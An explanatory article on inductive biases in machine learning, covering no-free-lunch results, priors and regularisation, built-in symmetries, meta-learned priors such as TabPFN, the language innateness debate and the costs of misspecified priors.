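# Built-in inductive biases in machine learning: small-data learning, irreversible actions and safety

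## What an inductive bias is and where it is built in

An inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes a learning system prefer one generalisation over another. In machine learning, a program learns a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The examples are finite and the rule must also cover other cases, so something besides the examples has to determine how it handles them. Designers have long chosen inductive biases to get good results from little data. Some researchers also want to use them for safety. They want to build into a system, before it learns its task, a tendency to avoid irreversible actions, behave predictably and report uncertainty honestly.

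Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of bias in a 1980 paper, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and Desjardins, 1995) quotes him as defining it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. The term is neutral here. Gordon and Desjardins illustrate it with a program that learns which blocks are stable on a table. The program is given two examples, a small blue cube that stands still and a small red sphere that rolls off. Both "blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" fit these examples, but the two rules disagree about a small blue sphere. A program that considers colour before shape will wrongly predict that it is stable.

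### Three points, two curves

The same thing happens with numbers. Take three measurements: 0 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2. The straight line y = x passes through all three, and so does the wavy curve y = 3x³ − 9x² + 7x. At x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 21, but the measurements give no reason to choose between them. Adding any multiple of x(x − 1)(x − 2) to the line produces another curve through the same points, so infinitely many curves fit. More measurements would rule out many of them but still leave infinitely many. Predicting 3 therefore relies on a preference for straight lines that did not come from the data.

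In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) study rules that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible settings of seven on/off switches. If a learner sees the right answers for 64 settings, 2⁶⁴ rules (about 2 × 10¹⁹) fit those answers. A learner that picks one of these rules at random, with no preference among them, does no better than guessing by coin flip on the other 64 settings.

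### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Wolpert (1996) proved a formal version of this observation in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely, if any two learning algorithms A and B are scored only on cases outside the training set, A does better than B on as many target rules as B does better than A. The result also applies to cross-validation, the common practice of choosing the method that did best on held-out data. Averaged over all possible targets, this works no better than choosing the method that did worst.

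Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a no-free-lunch example small enough to check by hand. Each morning, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only whether earlier ones were. Three mornings allow eight histories and 128 prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is wrong half the time, even one that predicts a tasty breakfast after two bad ones.

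The result depends entirely on giving the eight histories equal weight in the average. Equal weights amount to assuming that past breakfasts carry no information about the next, and in such a world nobody can learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore hold that Wolpert must justify the equal weights and has not done so. Wolpert never claimed that algorithms perform equally in practice, and in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) he denied that the theorems are a reason to assume a uniform distribution. He also replies, fairly, that knowing the real world is not uniform isn't enough to choose an algorithm, because the choice depends on how the world departs from uniformity.

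In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) propose that real datasets and neural networks share a bias towards simplicity. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, with adjustable numbers called weights that are set during training. Nearly every dataset drawn uniformly at random is incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the dataset can reproduce it. Real datasets compress well, and so do the rules that neural networks tend to learn. The group reshaped tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and fed them to networks designed for vision. The networks still generalised, although the tables have no spatial structure. A bias towards simplicity seems to help on many kinds of data, but it is not always the best one. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports experiments in which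 networks did better on some datasets after a change to their design led them to more complex solutions.

A weaker theorem holds regardless of the dispute over averaging. Every algorithm that works from data alone fails in some situation where another algorithm succeeds. How much this matters for current systems has to be measured, and Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured some of it in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*. They trained more than 6,000 small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and varied the activation function, the curve that determines each unit's output from its input. Curves tuned to a dataset improved results on all seven datasets they tried. Curves tuned to school mathematics did worse than the standard ones on ordinary language and computer code, while curves tuned to language did about as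 well as the standard ones on mathematics. The models had at most 120 million weights, and it is not known whether the gains persist in large models. The group measured only how well the models predicted text or answered the mathematics questions.

### Bayes' rule, penalties, and the other meaning of "bias"

Probability theory has an exact way to write a preference down. Let h be a hypothesis and D the data. Bayes' rule is

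P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D).

The prior, P(h), is the probability the learner gives hypothesis h before seeing the data D. The likelihood, P(D | h), measures how well h accounts for the data, and the posterior, P(h | D), is the probability the learner gives h after seeing the data. P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, so it doesn't affect how they compare. When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, their likelihoods are equal, so any difference between their posteriors comes from their priors.

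Most practitioners never write a prior. They add a penalty to the loss, the number that training makes as small as possible, and call this regularisation. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a polynomial with many powers of x and penalises the higher powers more heavily. If wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and the penalty doubles with each power, the loss is

L(w) = −log P(D | w) + Σⱼ 2ʲ wⱼ².

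For the three measurements above, the line has the single coefficient w₁ = 1 and a penalty of 2. The wavy curve has coefficients 7, −9 and 3 and a penalty of 98 + 324 + 72 = 494. If the measurements are precise, so that missing a point adds a lot to the loss, training ends at the line or very close to it, although the model could have represented the wavy curve. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule shows that −log P(w | D) equals −log P(D | w) − log P(w) plus a constant, and the penalty corresponds to −log P(w). Minimising this loss therefore means finding the most probable coefficients under a prior that concentrates each of them near zero, more tightly for higher powers.

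Statisticians also use "bias" in a different sense. Lecture notes from the University of Washington split a model's expected squared error into noise in the labels, bias and variance. Bias here is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over many training sets, and variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to the next. If each of the three measurements contains independent noise of variance σ², the best-fitting straight line's prediction at x = 3 has a variance of about 2.3σ², compared with 19σ² for a parabola through the same points. The line's stronger inductive bias reduces the variance to about an eighth of the parabola's, but if the truth is curved, the line's prediction also has a statistical bias that averaging over many training sets does not remove.

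### Where designers put a bias

*The FIL Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on tasks where each round of feedback is expensive, uses a scheme from earlier work. In this scheme, prior knowledge can enter at four stages: the training data, the set of hypotheses, the learning algorithm and the choice of the final hypothesis. A slightly finer division is useful for neural networks.

A network's architecture determines which units connect and what each one computes. Each component has an assumption built in, and *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) lists several of these in a table. Stacking many layers builds in the assumption that complicated functions are compositions of simpler ones. For attention, the operation by which a transformer weighs the parts of its input against each other, the assumption is that reordering the inputs should only reorder the outputs. For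 convolution, which applies one small filter across an image, the assumption is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

The random weights a network starts with are also a source of bias, because their spread favours some functions over others before training begins. Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million random sets of weights for a ten-layer network and recorded which rule over the 128 switch settings each one computed. With a narrow spread, simple rules came up far more often than complex ones. With eight times the spread, this preference weakened, and after training on 64 switch settings those networks generalised much worse when the true rule was simple. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex rules. *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior* (2026) points out that the random weights also fix which examples the network treats as close together before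 it has learned anything. Its method copies this starting geometry from a network of a different design, which improves later performance even when the copying uses pure noise as data. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) reviews work that gave transformers a spatial structure at the start, with gains on small and medium datasets, but cautions that training may not preserve the structure.

The most direct place to build in a bias is the loss, where a designer can add a term that penalizes anything unwanted. A common penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero and so builds in the assumption that few inputs matter. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) gives this penalty as a simple example of the general trade-off, in which a less flexible model needs fewer examples. In systems that act, the reward serves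 the same purpose as the loss.

The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step. As *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes, the architecture fixes the class of functions and the optimiser selects one from it. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. Starting from identical weights, the network forgot less of the earlier versions when trained with Shampoo, which takes account of how changes to different weights interact, than with either of two standard optimisers. It also stored what it had learned in fewer dimensions. They present this as closer to a thought experiment than a method, but they point out that a large network is hard to redesign after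 its initial training, while anyone who trains it further can still choose the optimiser. Test scores may not reveal the optimiser's effect. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes financial forecasting models that learned different functions depending on the optimiser, even though their errors were statistically indistinguishable.

Mitchell's definition of bias excludes training data, but designers use data for the same purpose. For example, they can add rotated copies of every picture so that a classifier learns to ignore orientation. Data and bias can substitute for each other, and *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) uses this to define a measure of the least information a bias must supply for a learner to generalise from a fixed amount of data.

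### Hard, soft and innate

A hard bias is a restriction that no amount of data can override. In Bayes' rule it is a prior of exactly zero, which stays zero no matter what it is multiplied by. A learner that can represent only straight lines will fit a straight line even to a million points on a circle. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, pointed out that a program with a fixed language for describing concepts cannot learn a concept that the language cannot express. They proposed letting the program extend its language.

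A soft bias is a preference that enough contrary data can override, such as a penalty on a polynomial's higher powers. Wilson argues that soft biases make hard ones unnecessary. He fitted polynomials of order 2, order 15, and order 15 with a penalty that increases with the power to problems of different complexity, using small and large training sets. The penalised polynomial matched or outperformed the others in every case because it used its higher powers only when they were needed to fit the data. This argument is persuasive for accurate prediction, but it applies less easily to a rule that a system must never break, because a designer may want to ensure that no amount of data can override it.

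A feature of a machine is innate if it is set before the machine learns the task, regardless of where it came from. In their language-model experiments, Teney and colleagues first trained several networks together with the shape of their activation functions. They then discarded the networks and froze the shapes, 128 numbers in all, into a new network with random weights. Those numbers are innate to the new network, although they were learned in earlier training. They are also permanent, but innate features don't have to be. The initial weights are innate too, and they start to change at the first step of training.

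### Biases over beliefs and biases over actions

Everything so far concerns what a model infers. A system that acts can also have a bias over actions, which changes what it does even when its beliefs stay the same. The vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. A state is the situation at a given moment, and an action is a choice open to the agent there. After each action the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function gives, for each state s, the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there if it follows policy π:

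V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

A penalty for irreversible change is a bias over actions, because it changes which actions an agent prefers without changing what it predicts. Suppose a robot must carry a cup to a desk and receives a reward of 10 on arrival. The short route takes two moves, the first of which breaks a vase. The long route takes four moves and does no damage. With γ = 0.9, the starting state is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the policy that takes the short route and 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 under the policy that takes the long one. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the policy with the higher value breaks it. If the designer subtracts 3 for the move that breaks the vase, the value of the short route falls to 6 and the robot takes the long route. The robot still predicts, as it did before the penalty, that the vase will break on the short route and stay intact on the long one.

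The two sorts of bias still depend on each other. Suppose the robot is unsure whether the vase would break and its prior puts the chance at one half. The expected penalty is then 1.5, the short way is worth 7.5, and the robot takes it. The penalty changes its route only if the chance is above 57%. Experience will correct the robot's belief, though some vases will break in the process. The penalty will stay the same, because it is not a claim about the world that a broken vase could confirm or refute. A larger reward can outweigh it, however. If the reward for delivery is 20, the short way is worth 15 after the penalty and the way round 14.58, so the robot takes the short way and breaks the vase. To rule that out, the designer would need a veto, which removes the action from the robot's choices regardless of the reward.

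### Why build a bias in

Scarce data is the oldest reason, and an inequality that Wilson discusses puts a figure on it. Take errors measured between 0 and 1, and n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis's true error is at most its error on the training data plus

√[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With δ at 5% and 100 examples, this margin is 0.14 for a hypothesis with a prior of one half and 0.29 for one with a prior of one in a million. With 10,000 examples, the margins are 0.014 and 0.029. A well-placed prior therefore helps a great deal when there are few examples, but its benefit becomes very small as the sample grows.

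Harmful errors are a separate reason to build in a bias, and more data does not remove it if the data must come from making those errors. A robot that learns from experience has to break a vase to find out that vases break. A designer may accept the loss of a vase, but if an error could kill a patient or destroy a power station, the designer has to build in the caution before the first trial.

Built-in biases also matter in situations that training cannot cover. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the simple task of repeating a sequence of two to ten symbols. The standard design failed completely on longer sequences. It had fitted its training examples, but those examples were consistent with both "repeat the sequence" and "repeat the sequence if it is short". A known change to how the network represents position, which builds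 in a preference for nearby symbols, gave it some accuracy on slightly longer sequences. Activation functions tuned on lengths up to 15 extended this to the test lengths of 16 to 20, though accuracy there remained imperfect.

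## How built-in structure lets a model learn from little data

If a designer builds prior knowledge about a task into a model, the model does not have to learn it from examples. Designers usually build symmetries into the architecture, such as the fact that a cat is still a cat when it appears in a different part of the picture. They can build in less exact knowledge by first training the network on many artificial tasks that reflect it. Both methods reduce the data a model needs, but only for tasks that resemble the ones the designer had in mind.

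### Symmetry in the architecture

Suppose one layer of a network turns a 32 by 32 greyscale image into another image of the same size. Each image has 1,024 pixels. A dense layer connects every input pixel to every output pixel with a separate weight, so it has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. A convolution computes each output pixel from only the 3 by 3 patch of input around it, using the same nine weights, called the kernel, at every position.

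Ignoring distant pixels leaves 8,836 connections, slightly fewer than 9 × 1,024 because patches at the border extend past the edge of the image. Using the same weights at every position then leaves only nine separate weights. A convolution is therefore a dense layer with two hard biases, which fix 1,039,740 weights at zero and tie the other 8,836 to nine shared values.

Sharing the weights makes the layer equivariant to shifts, meaning that a shifted input gives a correspondingly shifted output. For a single row of pixels, let x(i) be the brightness of pixel i and wₖ the kernel's weights. The convolution K computes

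(Kx)(i) = Σₖ wₖ x(i + k).

Let T shift the row t pixels to the right, so that (Tx)(i) = x(i − t). Then

(K(Tx))(i) = Σₖ wₖ x(i + k − t) = (Kx)(i − t) = (T(Kx))(i).

For example, a kernel that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it turns the row 0 0 5 5 0 0 into 0 0 5 0 −5 0. If the bright patch moves one place to the right, the output pattern moves with it, giving 0 0 0 5 0 −5. This can fail near the edges, where pixels drop out of the picture. A classifier needs the label to stay the same when the object moves, and averaging the output over all positions achieves this.

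Equivariance reduces the number of examples needed because each one also gives the answer for its shifted copies. Suppose the seven on/off switches from the previous section sit in a ring, and the designer knows that rotating the ring never changes the answer. The 128 settings then fall into 20 groups: all on, all off, and 18 groups of seven settings that are rotations of one another. Twenty examples, one from each group, determine the whole rule, which would otherwise take 128. The number of possible rules falls from 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁰, about a million. If the learner gives every possible rule the same prior, the margin of error in the inequality that Wilson discusses falls from 0.68 to 0.29 after 100 random examples. However, this learner can never represent a rule such as "the first switch is on".

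*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared architectures on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each network was trained on five images of each of 20 characters and then classified new images. After 200 training steps from random weights, the convolutional networks got 73.6% right, compared with 28.5% for dense networks, 11.9% for transformers and 5% for guessing. The comparison doesn't isolate equivariance, because the convolutional networks were also restricted to nearby pixels and had extra layers that average over small regions.

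### A prior in the initial weights

Some knowledge is hard to express as a symmetry, such as the fact that phrases in a language can repeat and nest inside one another, or that simple patterns are more common than complicated ones. Yang and Piantadosi wrote a Bayesian program whose prior over grammars encoded this kind of knowledge. It learned many aspects of syntax from ten or fewer examples, but it was far too slow to learn from millions of words of English. McCoy and Griffiths transferred a similar prior into a neural network in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025).

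McCoy and Griffiths first wrote the prior as a random generator of formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule, such as "one or more copies of AB", which gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The generator combines a few operations: joining strings, choosing between them, repeating them, nesting them (AB, AABB, AAABBB) and keeping two parts of a string in step. It produces languages that need few operations more often than complicated ones. McCoy and Griffiths could not simply reuse Yang and Piantadosi's prior, because 94.4% of the languages in a sample from it contained only one string, and a network would have learned very little from those.

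They then drew 25,000 languages from the generator. The last step was meta-learning, in which training adjusts a network's starting point so that it learns new tasks quickly. For each language, the procedure copies the network's weights θ and trains the copy on between 10 and 200 strings. It tests the copy on 1,000 strings from the same language, and then changes the original weights in the direction that would have lowered the copy's error. With a single training step for the copy, this is

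θ′ = θ − α∇L_train(θ), then θ ← θ − η∇L_test(θ′),

where L_train and L_test are the losses on the two sets of strings, and α and η are step sizes. The second gradient is with respect to the original θ. The procedure discards the copy and moves on to the next language.

A model with a single weight shows why a starting point can work as a prior. Suppose each training step moves the weight halfway to the value that best fits the examples, and the right value is usually near 5 across tasks. In a new task, 8 best fits a few noisy examples. If the weight starts at 5, one step moves it to 6.5, a compromise between past tasks and the new data. The bias toward 5 is soft, because further steps move the weight to 7.25 and then 7.63.

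McCoy and Griffiths trained an LSTM to predict the next symbol in a sequence. An LSTM is a network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of the earlier ones. Transformers learned the prior less well. Ordinary training on the same 25,000 languages, pooled together, also worked much worse than meta-learning.

The first test used 56 formal languages that the network had not seen, with 1 to 10,000 example strings. The score combined how many of the network's 25 most probable strings belonged to the language with how many of the language's 25 most probable strings the network could produce. The prior-trained network scored close to the Bayesian program at each amount of data. An identical network with random initial weights needed about ten times as many examples to reach a given score. The Bayesian program took between one minute and seven days per language, while the prior-trained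 network took at most five minutes.

The second test used 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. At that scale, the prior made little difference to ordinary next-word prediction. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the actual next word a higher probability. It was 19.66 for the prior-trained network and 19.75 for the standard network, a reliable difference of less than half a percent. In runs with less text or smaller networks, the prior often helped substantially and never did much harm, though its benefit did not consistently grow as the data shrank.

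McCoy and Griffiths also checked whether the networks gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. The prior-trained network did better on all four test sets, by at most about two percentage points. On two of the sets, much of the gain came from sentences with repeated structure, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Without those sentences, one set showed no significant difference and the other showed an advantage of half a percentage point.

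McCoy and Griffiths tested whether they had transferred the intended prior by removing one operation from the generator at a time. As expected, networks trained without the repetition operation needed more examples to learn formal languages that use repetition. On English text, the prior-trained network had shown a stronger tendency than the standard one to predict that a sentence it had just processed would be repeated. McCoy and Griffiths had attributed this to the operation that synchronizes two parts of a string, but removing that operation left the tendency unchanged. They conclude that the method reliably installs the intended bias for tasks like those in meta-training, but that its effects on other tasks are harder to predict.

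### A prior learned from synthetic tables

Most scientific and business data come in tables, with a row for each patient or customer and a column for each measurement. For about two decades, the best predictors for such data were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative, TabPFN, a transformer that learned to make predictions from tables by training on about 100 million artificial ones.

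To make each artificial table, a program draws a random graph of causes and effects and feeds random noise into it. Each connection in the graph transforms the values with a small neural network, a decision tree or a step that turns numbers into categories. The program uses some points in the graph as the table's columns and another as the target to predict. It also adds flaws found in real tables, such as missing entries. It then hides the target in some rows, and the transformer learns to fill it in from the rest of the table. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

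Given a real table, TabPFN takes in the labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without changing its weights. This is in-context learning, which is also how a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In McCoy and Griffiths's method the prior is a starting point that further training modifies, whereas in TabPFN it is part of a fixed procedure for turning data into predictions. The architecture adds a symmetry suited to tables, because it processes rows and columns without giving meaning to their order.

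A coin example shows why this training leads a network to approximate Bayesian prediction. Suppose half of the artificial tasks involve a fair coin and half a coin that always lands heads. Among tasks that begin with three heads, one in nine has a fair coin, so the next toss is heads in 17 out of 18 of them. On average, a network can do no better than to predict heads with a probability of about 94%, which is also the answer Bayes' rule gives. The mix of training tasks supplies the prior, so nobody has to write it as a formula or program the rule.

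Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. On classification, TabPFN with its default settings averaged 0.939 and took 2.8 seconds, while CatBoost, a leading gradient-boosted tree method, averaged 0.822 after four hours of tuning. On regression, which means predicting a number, TabPFN averaged 0.923 and CatBoost 0.875. CatBoost still won on some datasets. Rescaling magnifies gaps on datasets where all methods perform about equally well, so the scores do not measure how many more predictions were correct. TabPFN also matched default CatBoost with half the training rows, which is a more direct measure of the data saved.

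Hollmann and colleagues recommend tree methods for larger tables and for regression on functions with many abrupt jumps. TabPFN was also slow, taking 0.2 seconds to predict a single new row in a table of 10,000 rows, while CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds. TabPFN's developers have since raised the size limits, as described in *TabPFN-3.5*, a technical report from the company Prior Labs.

| Version | Year | Rows | Columns |
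|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2, the version tested above | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

These limits are approximate. The company's earlier report, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), gave a limit of 50,000 rows for that version, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists one of 200 columns for TabPFN-3.

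Comparisons with trees depend on how well the trees are tuned. *TabPFN-2.5* reports beating XGBoost, a tree method, on every small and medium-sized classification dataset, but XGBoost was run with its default settings. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 16 models on 51 datasets, found that models of TabPFN's type performed about as well as boosted trees or better on small data. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) found that these models had no advantage over older methods on medical data.

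According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the newest model ranks first on TabArena, and its most computation-heavy variant beats the best conventional method in 96% of comparisons. The developers ran these tests themselves, and even in their results, carefully tuned dense networks remain ahead on very large tables and when the test rows come from a later period or from a group, such as a hospital, that is absent from the training rows. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches those networks on later periods and new groups. Prior Labs responded to such weaknesses partly by correcting the model's prior through its training data. The generator of artificial tables now produces more tables in which the test rows belong to a new group.

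### Can initial weights replace architecture?

If training on artificial tasks can install a prior, a suitable architecture may be unnecessary. Bencomo and colleagues tested this by meta-training 430 networks of four types: dense networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. Their method learned the initial weights and also the size and direction of each weight's training step, so the results cannot be attributed to the initial weights alone.

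The easiest task was to learn a concept such as "red and not striped" from a few labelled objects. With five examples and random initial weights, accuracy after 200 steps ranged from 63.5% to 73.4%, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects appeared as pictures or as strings of bits. After meta-training, accuracy was between 82.3% and 85.8% after a single step, and most of the difference between architectures had disappeared.

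On Omniglot, meta-training raised the transformers from 11.9% to 89.6%, close to the convolutional networks' 94.9%. The LSTMs reached only 26%, so the architecture still mattered. When the practice tasks were less varied, with only ancient alphabets in meta-training, the convolutional networks still scored 89.8% on the test alphabets, but the transformers fell to 55.4%. A convolutional network is shift-equivariant whatever alphabets it practises on, while a transformer has to learn something equivalent from its practice tasks and can fail to if they are too narrow.

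The hardest test used remainders. The network is given noisy examples of the remainders when numbers from 0 to 99 are divided by a fixed divisor m, and has to predict the remainders for other numbers. The graph of these remainders is a sawtooth whose teeth are m units wide. Networks trained on odd divisors did fairly well on the even ones between them, with mean squared errors of roughly 1 to 2.5. When they were trained on divisors from 1 to 20 and tested on divisors from 21 to 40, the error exceeded 50 for every architecture. For comparison, always predicting the middle of the correct range would give an error of about 80.

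Even with more data, in the form of noisy remainders for all 100 numbers, every meta-trained network did worse than a network of the same type that took one training step from random weights. The LSTM was the most accurate network on familiar divisors and the least accurate on new ones, with an error of 113 when it received the numbers as bits. Its curves still resembled the narrower teeth from meta-training, although the examples clearly showed wider ones. The networks had a misspecified prior, because meta-training had prepared them for a set of functions that did not include the true one. One training step was not enough to correct it, and Bencomo and colleagues did not report results for the meta-trained networks after many more steps.

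They conclude that initial weights can override the influence of architecture in some settings, but that generalising far beyond the practice tasks requires something stronger. The Omniglot result supports the second claim for one kind of shift. None of the four architectures had a built-in property that helped with larger divisors.

### Language and the innateness debate

Whether people need built-in knowledge to learn a language is one of the oldest questions about inductive bias. Nativists think they do, while empiricists think general learning abilities are enough. Colombo (2017) points out in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* that both sides accept some innate structure but disagree about what kind. Empiricists propose a few general-purpose mechanisms, such as the ability to pick up statistical patterns. Nativists propose many mechanisms or bodies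 of knowledge that each serve one domain. An example is Noam Chomsky's Universal Grammar, which he proposed as an innate set of principles common to all human languages.

Colombo argues that describing the mind in terms of Bayesian priors does not settle the dispute, because a prior can itself come from experience. People interpret shading as if light came from above, but in one experiment, adults who could touch the objects they were judging shifted this assumption towards light from the side. Experience had changed a prior that looks like a good candidate for innate knowledge.

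The main nativist argument, called the poverty of the stimulus, is that children learn rules for which they hear little or no evidence, so something in the learner must explain how they do it. For example, English speakers accept "Who will the judge and the spy visit?" and reject "Who will the judge visit the spy and?", although hardly anyone tells them that the second is wrong. Language models produce grammatical text even though nobody wrote a grammar into them, which at least makes it harder to claim that no general-purpose learner could acquire grammar from examples.

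In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* (2026), Gabe Dupre explains why the success of language models doesn't show what a child could learn without innate help. Children hear an estimated 2 to 7 million words a year, so a ten-year-old has heard at most about 70 million. The latest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 100,000 times as much.

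Researchers have therefore trained models on more realistic amounts of text. In the BabyLM challenge, entrants get 10 or 100 million tokens, and some of their models learn a good deal of grammar. Dupre considers the results preliminary and encouraging to both empiricists and nativists. Researchers have also removed every example of a construction from the training text and checked whether the model learns it anyway. If it does, children may not need direct evidence of that construction either. McCoy and Griffiths's English experiment used 8.6 million words, which amount to between one and four years of a child's experience. The standard network predicted ordinary sentences almost as well as the one with a built-in linguistic prior, which favours the empiricists. The network with the prior did better on deeply repeated structure, which gives nativists some support. McCoy and Griffiths do not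 claim that children acquire their biases through meta-learning.

Nativists also argue that a language model is a poor guide to human learning if it learns "impossible" languages as easily as English. These are languages that could serve for communication but that children do not learn naturally, such as ones whose rules depend on counting words. Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found that language models had more trouble with the artificial languages than with English. Dupre notes that this finding creates a difficulty for empiricists who rely on it. A model that favours human-like languages resembles people more closely, but it is no longer evidence that learning can succeed without a bias towards such languages. To make both points, empiricists have to show that the preference comes from general constraints not specific to language.

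Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that language models do have inductive biases suited to language, but not the kind that much of linguistics expected. Chomsky's approach led linguists to look for a small set of categorical principles, with a few switches that a child sets for each language. The biases in large networks look more like a collection of soft preferences from many sources, some specific to language and some useful for many tasks. One is a preference for patterns in which words that help predict each other are close together. Futrell and Mahowald do not deny innate biases, but they conclude that the biases needed for language can be softer, and come from a wider range of sources, than many nativists assumed.

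In earlier work, networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order, although the correct rule depends on how phrases nest. Ahuja and colleagues later trained models on the same sentences with a different, more realistic objective, and those models learned the nested rule. The new objective supplied the missing bias without any innate grammar.

Rawski and Heinz reply that the contrast between hard and soft is confused, since every learner has a hard limit on the hypotheses it can represent. They add that it is misleading to call biases general when they depend on a particular architecture. Futrell and Mahowald accept that such limits exist but argue that they explain little, because a large network can represent a vast range of rules and which one it learns depends mostly on its preferences within that range. They have the better case on this point, as Wilson's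 penalised polynomial illustrates. Futrell and Mahowald also dispute that a good model of human learning must fail on impossible languages. They cite a 2003 study in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. They disclose that they both co-authored Kallini's study.

The dispute is also about what counts as having learned a language. Nativist arguments concern what speakers know, and Dupre doubts that models acquire the same knowledge even when they produce the same sentences. Models learn from text that reflects beliefs, intentions and slips as well as grammar, and the most compact description of that mixture need not contain a separate grammar. Output alone cannot show whether the knowledge is the same, so researchers look inside a model for grammatical information, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, and alter it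 to see whether the verb changes to match. Futrell and Mahowald read the results so far as evidence that models represent the kinds of structure linguists describe, though not always in the way people do.

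## When built-in structure stops helping or does harm

A built-in bias that fits the task reduces the amount of data a learner needs. If the bias is wrong, the learner needs extra data to undo it, and some errors cannot be corrected. An example with one unknown number shows how large these effects can be.

### What a wrong prior costs

Suppose a learner has to estimate how often an event happens, and the true rate is 20%. A convenient prior for a rate is the Beta distribution. A learner with the prior Beta(a, b) reasons as if it had already seen a cases in which the event happened and b in which it did not. After k events in n observations, its estimate is

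(a + k) / (a + b + n).

A Beta(90, 10) prior puts the rate near 90%. If the true rate is 20% and events occur in that proportion, the estimate after n observations is (90 + 0.2n) / (100 + n). It takes about 134 observations to fall below 50% and 1,300 to reach 25%. With the flat prior Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely, the estimate reaches 25% after ten observations.

Beta(20, 80) is about as strong as Beta(90, 10), but it is centred on the true rate. After ten observations, the raw frequency of events is typically off by about 13 percentage points, while the estimate from Beta(20, 80) is off by about one.

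A prior can also rule out the truth. Suppose the true rate is below 50%, but the prior gives zero probability to rates below 50% and equal weight to all higher rates. As data accumulate, the learner's estimate moves towards 50% but can't go below it.

| Prior | No data | 10 observations | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(90, 10) | 90% | 84% | 55% | 26% |
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 25% | 21% | 20% |
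| Beta(20, 80) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Flat, but only above 50% | 75% | 56% | 51% | 50% |

Both Beta(90, 10) and the prior that excludes rates below 50% are misspecified, meaning that they give the truth little or no probability. Only the learner that starts with Beta(90, 10) recovers. The other learner becomes more and more certain of the allowed value closest to the truth, so its confidence does not reveal the error.

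Nobody can write out the prior of a large neural network this way, so researchers compare how networks with and without a particular built-in structure perform as data and computing power grow.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building in structure comes from Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which describes a pattern he sees throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a program, and this always helps in the short term. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach based on search and learning, the two methods that Sutton thinks can use any amount of computing power. Those methods win in the long run because computing keeps getting cheaper.

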